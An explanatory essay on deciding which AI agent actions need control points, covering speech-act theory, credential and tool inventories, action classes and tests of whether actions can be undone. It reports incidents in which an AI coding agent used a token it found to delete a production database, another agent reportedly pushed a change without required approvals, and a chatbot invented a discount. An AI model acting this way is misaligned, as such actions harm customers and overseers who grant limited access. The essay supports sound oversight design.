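# Deciding which AI actions need a control point: sending, publishing, approving, committing, exporting and triggering further work

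## When AI help becomes an act of the institution

Banks, hospitals, public agencies and software firms use AI systems to help staff, for example by summarising a file or drafting a letter, and to act in the organisation's name, for example by sending that letter to a customer or moving money out of an account. The same product often does both, so the organisation has to decide which of its actions need a check before they take effect. Checking every action is self-defeating. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) observes that people who face too many permission prompts start clicking yes by reflex, while too few prompts let irreversible damage through.

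A customer complains about a late delivery, and an AI system drafts a reply that says "We have approved your refund of £240." While the draft is on a clerk's screen, the clerk can fix a mistake in a minute or discard the reply. Once the customer has read the same words in a sent letter, a mistake leaves the company in a dispute with someone who has the approval in writing. The same draft saved in a folder looks like the one on screen, but if a scheduled job mails the folder's contents every evening at six, the letter will go out without anyone choosing to send it.

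Whether AI help becomes an act of the institution depends on both what the system does and where its output goes. A common way to draw the line is by verb alone. A post on EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, lists "summarise", "draft" and "recommend" as advice, and "send", "approve", "update" and "delete" as actions. It separates them for a good reason: automation repeats, and a wrong decision that does little harm once becomes an incident when a system applies it to 5,000 tickets. The list works as a first sort, but it would class the saved refund letter as advice because the system only drafted it, even though a customer still gets the letter.

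### The working terms

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools. A tool call is one request by an AI system to other software, such as "send this message" or "update this record". *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on securing agents, describes a loop in which the agent proposes an action, separate software called the executor runs it, and the result becomes the agent's next observation.

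A model only produces output. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) explains that this output has force because it can become the input to a mechanism that holds credentials and commits transactions. A model that can do no harm in a chat window may therefore be able to move money when somebody connects it to a payments system. So the deployment is what needs classifying, meaning the model together with its tools, credentials, settings and place of use. LaPosta (2026), in *Echo Systems and the Consequence Boundary*, goes further and ties accountability to the deployment, the people who hold its keys and a log that lets others reconstruct events.

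Ordinary assistance is AI output that has no effect outside the conversation or draft until a person chooses to use it. A consequential action is AI output that changes something others rely on, binds or speaks for the institution, discloses information, or starts work nobody will check first. An organisation can add a control point, a place in a workflow where a person or a rule checks, limits, delays or stops an action before it takes effect.

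The best-known control point is sign-off, where a person approves a single AI action before it runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, describes two other common arrangements. An agent can act first and have a person review the results, or it can run freely until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or low confidence, stops it. Review after the act is a control point only if the result has not yet taken effect, which rules out reviewing a letter after the customer has read it.

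Sign-off also differs from approval, which is the institutional act of granting a loan, claim or request. A manager who lets the system send a refund letter has signed off the message, whether or not anyone has approved the refund, and someone can approve the refund without signing off the letter. A sign-off doesn't cover later edits. *From Intent to Execution Grant* lists permission that covers an earlier version of an action, rather than the final one, among the things that go wrong between proposal and execution.

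### Why some outputs are acts

Some sentences perform an act when someone says them. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, called such utterances performatives. His examples include "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". In the right circumstances, saying these words is the act of naming or betting, and the utterance is neither true nor false. Austin warned that performatives often have the grammar of plain statements. "We have approved your refund", for example, may report a decision that somebody recorded yesterday, or it may be the decision itself. Engineers later borrowed the idea for messages between programs. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the older agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL defined message types such as "request", "agree" and "propose", each with rules about what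 it commits the sender to.

A performative takes more than words, and Austin set out six conditions for one to succeed fully. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, and the people and circumstances must be right for it. The participants must carry it out both correctly and completely. If the procedure calls for certain thoughts or intentions, they must have them, and they must act accordingly afterwards. If any of the first four conditions fails, the act misfires and is void: a passer-by who smashes a bottle on the hull has not named the ship, and a purser who performs a wedding in the captain's place has not married the couple. If only the intentions or the later conduct are missing, the act is an abuse but still takes effect, as when someone makes a promise without intending to keep it.

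On Austin's scheme, a missing intention makes a promise hollow but not void, so a commitment sent by a company's system can have force even though software intends nothing. Austin thought that any other view would give people an excuse to escape their bets, and a company that disowns a letter because the software did not mean it is using the same excuse. According to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), the philosophers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argued in 2023 that generative language systems should not produce commitments or declarations, since they lack a body and a psychology. That may be sound advice about what such systems should produce, but it does not follow that a commitment has no force once a company's system has sent it.

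A lack of authority, however, does void an act. Institutions give roles delegated authority, the power to act for the institution, usually with limits on amount or subject. If the clerk's role allows refunds up to £100, a £240 approval from the clerk's desk misfires, but the customer cannot see the limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a firm deals with a customer's agent without knowing whether the customer authorised it or how far. A void act can still do damage because, as Austin noted, "without effect" does not mean without consequences. The customer may have spent the £240 before anyone finds the misfire.

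A word in a database can create an obligation, and the philosopher Searle's formula in *Human Social Reality and Language* explains how: X counts as Y in context C. A piece of paper, for example, counts as a twenty-euro note because people collectively accept that it does. Some utterances create such facts directly, as when a chair adjourns a meeting by declaring it adjourned, and these facts carry rights and duties. The formula can also be applied repeatedly, with the Y at one level becoming the X at the next. When an adjuster with the right authority enters "approved" in the claims system, the entry counts as approval of the claim, and the approval counts as a debt to the claimant, which the payments office then has a duty to pay. The same word in a chat window does not count as approval, so it creates no debt or duty.

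Administrators call the claims database a system of record, meaning the database or file an institution treats as the authoritative account of a matter. Philosophers have disagreed about whether an entry in such a system is the thing itself or only represents it. In an exchange titled *The Construction of Social Reality*, Barry Smith objected to Searle's earlier view that a blip on a computer disk could count as money, arguing that the blip is a record of money. Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* also treats the bank's entry as a representation, and adds that changes in the amount of money you have consist entirely in changes to that entry. The disagreement hardly matters for deciding what an agent may write to, because an agent that edits the balance has changed what the customer can spend.

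*Document Acts* (Smith, 2014) comes closest to the refund letter case. Unlike speech, documents last, and they can go on having effects without their makers. A document's effect depends on who signed it, whether they had the authority to sign, and the channel it travels through. Smith's example is a tax form. A completed form is a record of answers, and signing it turns it into an attestation. Once the taxpayer files it, it becomes input to the tax authority's processing and may lead to corrections, penalties or a prosecution, even though the figures have not changed since the taxpayer entered them.

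When the saved refund letter becomes an act depends on how commitment is defined. *Cordon* (2026), a system for controlling what agents do through tools, treats a side effect as committed when it becomes durable or visible outside, which for the letter is the mailing at six o'clock. *Voice Agents* (2026) places its "commitment boundary" earlier, at the point where an interpretation enters persistent state or becomes a request eligible for execution, which for the letter is the save. The earlier moment is the better guide for placing a control point, unless somebody looks through the folder before six. According to *Cordon*, whether an effect should go ahead may also depend on evidence scattered over many earlier steps. A check limited to the mailing step can confirm that the letter has an address, but not that anyone approved the refund.

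### Four marks of a consequential action

An action is consequential if it has any one of four marks. Two of them, changing a state that others rely on and making a binding statement, come from Austin and Searle. The other two come from the effects that documents and data have once they leave the conversation.

**It changes a state others rely on.** An agent that posts a payment to a customer's account clearly does this. An agent that tags an insurance claim "possible duplicate" is a doubtful case, because no money moves and the tag is only an opinion. It depends on who reads the field and whether they act on it without checking. If the tag appears only in one adjuster's private view, it is ordinary assistance. If the whole office sorts its queue by that field and the claimant waits three weeks longer as a result, the tag has changed a state others rely on.

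**It binds or speaks for the institution.** Air Canada's chatbot offered a customer a bereavement discount that did not exist. The airline argued, as LaPosta recounts, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the information in 2024. The case also clarifies that, in the definition of ordinary assistance, the "person" who chooses to use the output must be someone on the institution's side who can still correct it, because a customer who reads the answer has already received it. An internal assistant that answers questions about parental leave is harder to classify. If a personnel officer asks how many days an employee has left before writing to her, the answer is a draft. But if the employee asks the assistant herself, her employer has given her a figure, and she may book flights based on it. A court might or might not hold the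 employer to that figure, but it is safer to treat the assistant as having spoken for the firm.

**It discloses information.** Emailing a patient's file to an outside address does this. A web search can too, although most people would think of it as reading. A query that contains a patient's name and diagnosis sends both to another company's server. *PROVISO* rightly counts transmitting data and exposing information as external effects, alongside changing state. A search has this mark when its query contains something the recipient has no right to know. Stopping the agent afterwards does not help much because, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, cancelling a tool call does not remove copied data.

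**It starts work nobody will check first.** The saved refund letter is a clear case because the scheduled job is a downstream trigger, an automatic process that starts when an AI output reaches a certain place or state. Routing is less clear. In EngX's ladder of AI tasks, which runs from "suggest" and "draft" through "route" to "execute", routing means sending a prepared request to the right place for approval, "either a person or a workflow step". An agent that routes a £40 refund to a person who reads the request has only asked for approval, but if it routes the refund to a workflow step that automatically grants every refund under £50, it has in practice paid it.

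### Why the last stage of automation is not the boundary

Research on automation offers an older division that might seem a simpler way to separate help from action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For the refund, that means fetching the complaint and the delivery record, working out the delay and the sum due, choosing a refund over a voucher, and sending the letter with the money. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Control points may be needed before the fourth stage, even though the first three look like help and only the fourth looks like action.

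Real deployments break that rule in both directions. The web search containing the patient's name belongs to the acquisition stage, but it discloses patient information. Analysis can also have consequences. *Never the Number* (2026) discusses systems whose readers act on an answer without auditing it, including those that produce ward-level clinical summaries and stock reports. A wrong figure in a ward summary can change a patient's treatment even if the system never touches a drug order. At the stage of selecting a decision, a recommendation that nobody re-examines can effectively become the decision. Plenty of execution, however, is harmless. An agent can rename files in its own scratch folder, or run a test on a copy of the data that nobody else uses, without showing any of the four marks.

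Parasuraman and colleagues developed the four stages to help decide which functions to automate and how far. They judged a design first by its effect on the human operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and second by its reliability and the risks of a decision's consequences. The stages are still useful for finding where in a process an output arises, but to tell whether the output is consequential, you have to follow it to the people outside the process who will rely on it.

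Once an organisation has found a mark, it still has to choose a control level, meaning how freely the action may proceed, based on role, task, system and risk. Role is the AI system's position and the authority the institution has delegated to it. Task is what it does in that role, such as drafting a refund letter or sending one. System is the deployment and everything connected to it, including any scheduled job that the person who set up the folder doesn't know about. Risk is the harm a wrong action could do, how many people it could reach and whether anyone could repair it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns that having an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone.

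## Listing what the system can do and what each action sets off

An organisation can't look for the four marks until it knows which actions its system can take, and the people who run the system often know only what they bought it to do. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, observe that teams deploying agents do not always measure how far those agents can reach. An organisation can find out by making an inventory of actions in four steps: listing the tools, listing what the credentials allow, listing every place where output lands, and following each output to whatever reads it next.

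### Taking the inventory

The tool list is usually the easiest to get, because developers have to describe each tool to the model before the model can call it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, although Stein estimated use from downloads and could not see how often agents called the tools. An organisation can sort its own list the same way as a first pass, but the categories reveal little about what general-purpose tools can do. For example, a tool that clicks a mouse is a single entry on the list, but it lets an agent do almost anything a person logged in at that screen could do.

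Tools for business software can be just as vague. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) lists 21 tools for an agent that works in Microsoft's finance and operations software. Six find and edit records directly or look up how the records are organised. Thirteen operate the screens as a person would, by opening forms, setting values and clicking controls. The other two find and run custom actions on the server. Clicking a control might close a help panel or post an invoice, so the inventory has to list the controls the agent can use.

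The next items to list are the system's credentials, the keys and permissions that other software checks before it carries out a request. They often allow more than the job requires. Google describes Gmail's `gmail.compose` permission as "Manage drafts and send emails", so an assistant installed only to write drafts has permission to send them too. By contrast, Microsoft's *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission lets an application create and edit mail but not send it. However, Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* warns that an application running under its own token, with an administrator's consent to send mail, can send it as any user, so a tool named "reply to customer" might be able to send mail as the chief executive.

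An AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the company had created a token for adding and removing web domains at its hosting provider, Railway, without knowing that the same token could delete stored data. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it while trying to fix an unrelated problem. The credential list therefore has to include every key the agent could find, as well as those it was meant to have. An action's effect can also depend on the route the agent takes. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since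 added the 48-hour window to the interface.

An account that suits a person may be too broad for an agent. In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending was briefly interrupted. Gizmodo, citing a Financial Times report, wrote that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had an engineer's permissions and pushed a change without the two approvals normally required. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role, which its spokesperson told The Stack had "broader permissions than expected". In either case, a list of the role's actual permissions could have exposed the problem beforehand. Hsu and colleagues recommend that the organisation compare its written policy with the live credential and record any conflict, such as a credential that allows writing when the policy allows only reading.

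The third list covers destinations, including minor ones. An agent that updates a customer's record may also leave a line in an activity log, save a working file to a shared folder and send a query to a search company. The organisation then identifies which people, scheduled jobs and automatic rules read each destination. The destination's administrator can usually list the jobs and rules, and a harmless test entry left in place for a day or two may reveal others. The organisation can stop tracing the output when it reaches a person who will examine it and can still correct it, or when it has left the organisation. The saved refund letter, for example, goes from the folder to the six o'clock job to the customer.

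This last step is also a way to check a common safeguard. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, recommend "write staging", in which an agent creates a provisional record and a separate step later makes it authoritative. They treat the provisional record as reversible because someone can discard it without changing the official record. But discarding it reverses everything only if nothing has acted on the provisional record in the meantime.

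Some organisations can't produce a complete tool list. Hsu and colleagues describe platforms on which agents pick up tools as they work, such as one at the payments company Stripe that connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. They propose recording the most that any session on such a platform can do and enforcing that limit in software. Where a mix of old systems makes the tools hard to list, they recommend scrutinising the deployment closely, even if its owners say it has little autonomy.

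### How much one entry should cover

An organisation could classify a product, a deployment, a tool, a single call or a whole workflow. The product is too broad because buyers set it up differently. Safin and Balta point out that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and permission to change it in another. The deployment is the right unit for assigning responsibility to an owner, but one deployment can both summarise invoices and pay them. A single control level for that deployment would either require sign-off on every summary or let payments through without it.

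Tools vary widely in how much they do. The catalogue in *AnyAct* (2026), a paper on agents that operate desktop software, has one tool that reads a zoom setting and another that carries out a whole procedure for summarising revenue by promotion. A single tool can also be too broad to classify by name. Suppose a university's assistant has a database tool called "run query". It can use the tool to count this week's applications, list every applicant's home address, correct a misspelled surname or delete last year's records. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) attaches labels such as "read" and "destructive" to tools, but no single label fits all four of these calls. The right label depends on the arguments, which are the details the agent fills in when it calls the tool.

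One remedy is to narrow the tool so that it accepts only certain targets or values, whatever the model attempts. Safin and Balta call this "tool fencing". If the university replaces "run query" with "look up one application by its number", the name describes the action again and the tool needs only one entry in the list.

Classifying single calls has the opposite weakness, because it can miss what several calls set off together. Suppose an agent prepares supplier payments. It reads an invoice, updates the bank details on the supplier's record and marks the invoice "ready", and at five o'clock the accounts software pays every invoice with that mark. None of the agent's three calls moves money. Someone who checks only the second call sees a clerical correction, although a wrong account number there would send the whole payment to a stranger. Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem across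 several agents, where one retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, and together they carry out an action that none of them has the power to take alone.

A practical entry in the list covers one kind of action with one destination, within a named deployment. Calls can share an entry if differences in their arguments don't change what happens next. A second pass through each workflow adds outcomes that can't be seen from any single call, such as "pay a supplier".

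### Twelve classes of action

Hsu and colleagues offer a shared vocabulary for these entries. They wrote it for banks, but most of it applies elsewhere.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility, according to Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Look up transactions, search a policy | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score a case, run a simulation | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos, code | Fully reversible |
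| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome, set priorities | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, place a hold | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
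| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, pass on credentials | Amplifying |

The order also reflects how serious the consequences are. Changing permissions ranks above moving money because an agent that can alter its own access may gain other actions on the list. Classifying an action still requires knowing its destination. Safin and Balta rate sending email as reversible, while Hsu and colleagues rate external communication as hard to reverse, and both ratings can be right. In Safin and Balta's example, a public body forwards incoming documents to the responsible unit, where staff can notice a misdirected one, whereas a customer who receives the wrong letter has no reason to send it back.

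Hsu and colleagues use the classes to write a set of permitted actions and a set of prohibited actions for each deployment. The coding agent in their example may read code, run tests, draft changes and open a pull request (a proposal to change the shared code). It may not merge that proposal, deploy software, alter access controls or read stored secrets such as passwords. Opening a pull request belongs to A5, but permission to do so does not extend to the other actions in that class.

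Another of their examples is an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts. It may read case data, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but it may not close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer or file a report. Neither list mentions writing a case note. Under Hsu and colleagues' rule, a deployment fails its claim if its credentials allow any class of action outside the permitted set, so an unlisted class counts as forbidden. The prohibited set is still useful because it gives testers specific actions to try to provoke. Hsu and colleagues say in the draft that it is an open question how consistently different reviewers would sort the same actions.

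Hsu and colleagues also use the classes to argue that autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. Judged only by the actions involved, they rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The reading agent may reach a wrong conclusion, but it can't move money. If someone carelessly approves a mistaken transfer, the bank may never recover the payment. They acknowledge that access to sensitive data can materially raise a read-only agent's risk, and they record that sensitivity separately from the action class. Their reversibility ratings for reading and analysis also leave out data leakage and theft through security flaws. The comparison is therefore more convincing for an agent that reads published share prices than for one that reads customer files and could disclose them through a web search.

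The comparison also shows a weakness in the table. If the assistant only prepares the transfer and a person releases it in the bank's software, the assistant's action is a draft (A3), which the table lists as fully reversible. The assistant counts as the riskier system only if the classification includes what releasing the transfer sets off.

A draft or recommendation is fully reversible only while somebody reads it and is prepared to reject it. Hsu and colleagues account for this elsewhere in the paper by assigning a higher level of autonomy when approval logs show that people accept proposals by reflex, but the action class stays the same. Somebody who looks only at the permitted set will see "recommend" and won't know that nobody has rejected the agent's recommendations in a year. If the analyst in the financial-crime example always agrees with the agent, the agent is in effect closing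 cases, which its prohibited set forbids. A4 also includes setting priorities, which can take effect without anyone approving them and can have effects that nobody can reverse, such as the insurance claimant's three-week delay.

It is safer to put a draft or recommendation in the same class as the action that follows it, unless the organisation can show that people change or reject some of what they receive.

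### An inventory for an admissions assistant

Suppose a university gives its admissions office an assistant that answers applicants' questions, reads personal statements and checks that applications are complete. Each row in the inventory of the assistant's actions records the action, the credential it uses, its destination, what reads the output next and the owner, who must correct the outcome if it is wrong.

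| Action | Credential | Destination | What reads it next | Who owns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a question about fees | Gmail permission to manage drafts, which also allows sending | Drafts folder of the admissions mailbox | An admissions officer, who edits the reply and sends it | The officer who sends it |
| Suggest a score for a personal statement | Database account that can edit every field, including the final decision | Score field on the application | A sorted list, from which the panel reads the top 300 of 2,000 | The chair of the panel |
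| Mark an application "incomplete" | The same database account | Status field on the application | A nightly job that emails the applicant, and a rule that withdraws the application after 14 days | The head of admissions |

Under the twelve classes, these actions count as a draft, a recommendation and an internal record, and Hsu and colleagues would rate all three as reversible. Only the draft reply is ordinary assistance, because an officer reads it and can discard it. But the assistant's credential also allows it to send the reply itself. Every permission on Google's list that covers drafting also covers sending, so the university can't fix this by choosing a narrower one. It could instead put a small program between the assistant and the mailbox. The program would hold the permission and only create drafts.

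The score is a suggestion for the 300 applicants whose statements the panel reads, but it works as a rejection for the other 1,700, because the panel will never open their statements. If the panel read every statement in random order and saw the suggested score only after giving its own, the same tool call would be much closer to ordinary assistance. The assistant's instructions and permissions would be the same in both cases, so the university can only find the difference by checking how the score is used next.

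A classification can easily miss what an action sets off. Stein's survey of tools measures stakes by how much decisions matter in the occupation a tool supports, so it gives bulk grading of students as an example of a low-stakes action. But a grade can end up on a transcript, and another university may turn the student down because of it. The survey's measure may still be reasonable for comparing thousands of tools at once.

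Marking an application "incomplete" can lead to its withdrawal, although it looks like the most clerical of the three actions. If the assistant misreads a scanned transcript and sets this status, the applicant gets an email that night, and if she misses it, she loses her application two weeks later without any further action by the assistant. The IT department may have written the withdrawal rule years before, when a clerk set the status by hand and would have noticed that a transcript was merely hard to read. The head of admissions may not know that the rule exists, so the university should confirm that she accepts responsibility for the withdrawals before it puts her name in the last column. If neither she nor anyone else will accept it, the assistant should not set that field.

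## Testing whether an action can be undone

Most schemes for classifying AI agents' actions consider whether an action can be undone. Hsu and colleagues grade their twelve classes partly by how hard each is to undo. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, calls reversibility the most important of five properties of an action because it "converts an error into a cost". For example, a clerk who can discard a bad draft loses a minute, whatever caused the mistake. Reversibility is therefore easier to judge than many other criteria, since nobody has to predict how often the model will make mistakes or why.

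Whether an action can be undone also doesn't depend on who authorises it. Safin and Balta point out that a sign-off determines whether an action goes ahead, while undoing it depends on how the tool works and how much effort a rollback takes. A manager's permission doesn't make a sent refund letter any easier to get back from the customer.

### Reversible does not mean harmless

How easily a mistake can be undone doesn't determine how serious it is. If a company's public account posts "test test" by mistake, the company can't fully reverse it because some people will have already read it, but the mistake hardly matters. An order for £400,000 of steel matters a great deal, yet the buyer may be able to cancel it without charge until the supplier starts cutting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore scores severity separately, and *Can You Undo It?* warns against using reversibility as a substitute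 for severity.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that an action that can't be undone may carry less risk than one that can. The company had its model Claude rate 998,481 tool calls sampled from its customers' traffic. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Automatic meeting reminders can't be unsent, but they averaged 1.7 on a separate risk scale from 1 to 10. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8, although someone can usually put the containers back.

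The 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks. It still comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can often recover an earlier version of a file. Anthropic also rated each call on its own, so the figure can't include the combined effects of several calls. Some of the calls may have been simulations.

### The five classes

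By the oldest definition, which is strict, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, traces this definition to classical planning research. Database engineers added a weaker remedy, the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. It pairs each step of a long transaction with a compensating step to run if a later step fails.

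Compensation means making up for an action that can't be undone, for example with a refund or correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate software through its on-screen interface, gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification, which leaves the recipient with two messages instead of none.

*Can You Undo It?*, by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore, combines these ideas in five classes.

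| Class | What recovery takes | Illustration | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Look up a delivery date | Act |
| R1 Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state before any outsider sees the change | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Place an order that the buyer can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
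| R3 Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Remove a colleague's access to a system | Ask each time |
| R4 Irreversible | No remedy exists, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Send a patient's file to the wrong address | Never act alone |

A person can authorise an R4 action, but the agent can't take it on its own. The classes describe a call that succeeds as requested, so they don't cover malfunctions. If a call has several effects, its class is that of the worst effect. A call that the software doesn't recognise counts as irreversible unless a trusted label from the tool's maker supports a lower class.

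Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools and put 333 in the "no effect" class. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These proportions don't conflict with Anthropic's much lower figure of 0.8%, because a catalogue counts each tool once, however rarely anyone uses it.

### Three conditions for restoration

Restoration means returning things to their earlier state with nothing lost and nobody outside having seen or acted on the change. *Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for it:

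1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor (the agent or the person it works for) already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first condition. It can show that a customer's credit limit was £5,000 yesterday, but it can't restore that limit, and it can't help if a shop has already refused the customer's card.

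Deleting PocketOS's database failed the second and third conditions, even though the company eventually got its data back. Only staff at its hosting provider, Railway, could recover the data, and by then the car rental firms that depend on PocketOS had opened for business without it. The two companies disagree about the first condition. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so one command deleted both. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off site.

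The third condition is the hardest to apply, because many changes send notifications as a side effect. If an agent moves a meeting, the calendar emails everyone invited. *Can You Undo It?* treats deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible, but if a notification is incidental, it classes the action by whether someone can reverse the underlying change. By that rule, moving the meeting could count as restorable, even though a guest may have rebooked a train before the agent moves it back. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. An organisation that has already traced where its outputs go should consider the email when classing the action, because it knows who will read it.

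### What happened when the researchers tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery for files, code, databases and browser drafts. They wrote the test material themselves and chose cases to check particular claims about recovery, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often.

The file experiment used four versions of a text that differed in character set and line endings. The researchers saved a copy, made an edit of the kind an agent would make, and then in some runs changed a different paragraph, as a colleague might. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit in all four cases. A more cautious rule restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. This protected the colleague's work in all four cases but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the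 current file, worked best. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four cases. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

Git stores successive versions of code, and each saved version is a commit. The documented way to undo a commit, a soft reset, worked in 2 of 2 ordinary cases. When the commit came in the middle of merging two lines of work, the same undo restored the files but lost Git's record of the pending merge in 2 of 2 cases. A programmer who then committed again could save the combined work as an ordinary change, with no link to the second line of work. The undo also failed in 2 of 2 cases where a contributor had made a commit after the agent's. Going back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on disk.

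A database experiment shows why the planning definition of reversibility isn't enough. The researchers created a table, added a row as a later user might, and then undid the first step by deleting the table. This also deleted the row in 2 of 2 cases. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have reported a perfect recovery.

When existing data was changed, the usual rollback command did nothing, because the tool had already made the change permanent before returning an answer. Saving the old value beforehand worked, provided it was written back only if the agent's value was still there. This repaired the record if nobody had changed it since, and otherwise kept the colleague's newer value.

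In the browser experiment, the researchers typed two drafts into several kinds of web form, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor, the kind with buttons for bold and italics. A page that saved every keystroke locally restored the whole draft in all three. The researchers ran the browsers in different ways, so the difference between Safari and the other two may not be due to the browser alone. Whether closing a tab loses a draft still depends on the website, so "close tab" doesn't belong in one class for all of them.

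In these tests, the tool was always a Git commit, but whether the undo worked depended on whether a merge was pending and what a colleague did next. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an agent's actions by their effect on the outside world and calculates a "reversibility ratio" for each task. The results count against its claim that this ratio is fixed by the task's tools and known before the work begins. A ratio worked out from the tool list could still help an organisation decide where to look first.

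### How far to trust the labels

Sufi, one of the two coauthors, also reviewed the draft labels for 150 of the 536 tools. He left two unrated for lack of evidence. His other 148 ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher (harder to undo) for 67 and were lower for 6. He agreed least often with the "restorable" label, keeping it for only 1 of 31 tools. He changed 15 to "compensable", 10 to "hard to recover" and 5 to "irreversible".

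The review can't show whether the labels are about half right, because neither set of ratings can serve as the correct answer. Sufi rated the first nine tools one by one, then approved an AI system's proposed ratings for the remaining 139 in batches. AI had also helped to draft the original labels. At least one proposed rating was plainly wrong. A browser search tool was rated as having no effect, although it has an option that writes the results to a file. Other differences came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change.

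The sample also over-represents the rare labels. It included every "restorable" tool but only 34 of the 333 labelled "no effect", a label Sufi mostly left unchanged. Weighting the results by how common each label is in the catalogue raises the match to about 74%, but that figure still measures only the agreement between two AI-assisted opinions.

Waghmare and Sufi tested their own system, using classes, labels and experiments they designed themselves. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the perfect score shows only that the software follows them. The recovery experiments deserve more trust, because whether a row is lost doesn't depend on who labelled the tool, and because the researchers published the Git result even though it undermines one of their own "restorable" labels. When a coauthor reviewed 31 "restorable" tools,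 only one kept the label, so an organisation shouldn't accept that label for its own tools without trying the undo.

### A test to run before relying on an undo

Published documents rarely show whether an agent's action can be undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 40 clearly described the tools but only 2 clearly described recovery. One person classified the documents, the sample wasn't representative, and the systems may have recovery features that haven't been described publicly. The paper didn't count a retry as recovery, since issuing a refund a second time doesn't help if the first went to the wrong person.

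An organisation can find out for itself by trying each action on a test record:

1. Name the affected state. List everything the action changes, including any messages and jobs it sets off, and save the earlier values somewhere the action can't reach.
2. Perform the undo, using the account and route that would be available after a real mistake.
3. Repeat the test with a colleague making changes after the agent has acted, once in the same field and once elsewhere in the record. Check that both changes survive the undo.
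4. Note who could have seen the change before the undo, and what they might have done about it.
5. Note when the undo stops working, and compare that with how long the organisation usually takes to notice a mistake.

The second step would have shown that Railway's dashboard could undo a deletion but its programming interface couldn't. Anyone who had tested the undo in the dashboard would have seen it work and wrongly concluded that the agent's deletions could be undone. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer used the same command on the wrong storage volume and asked for the data back. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

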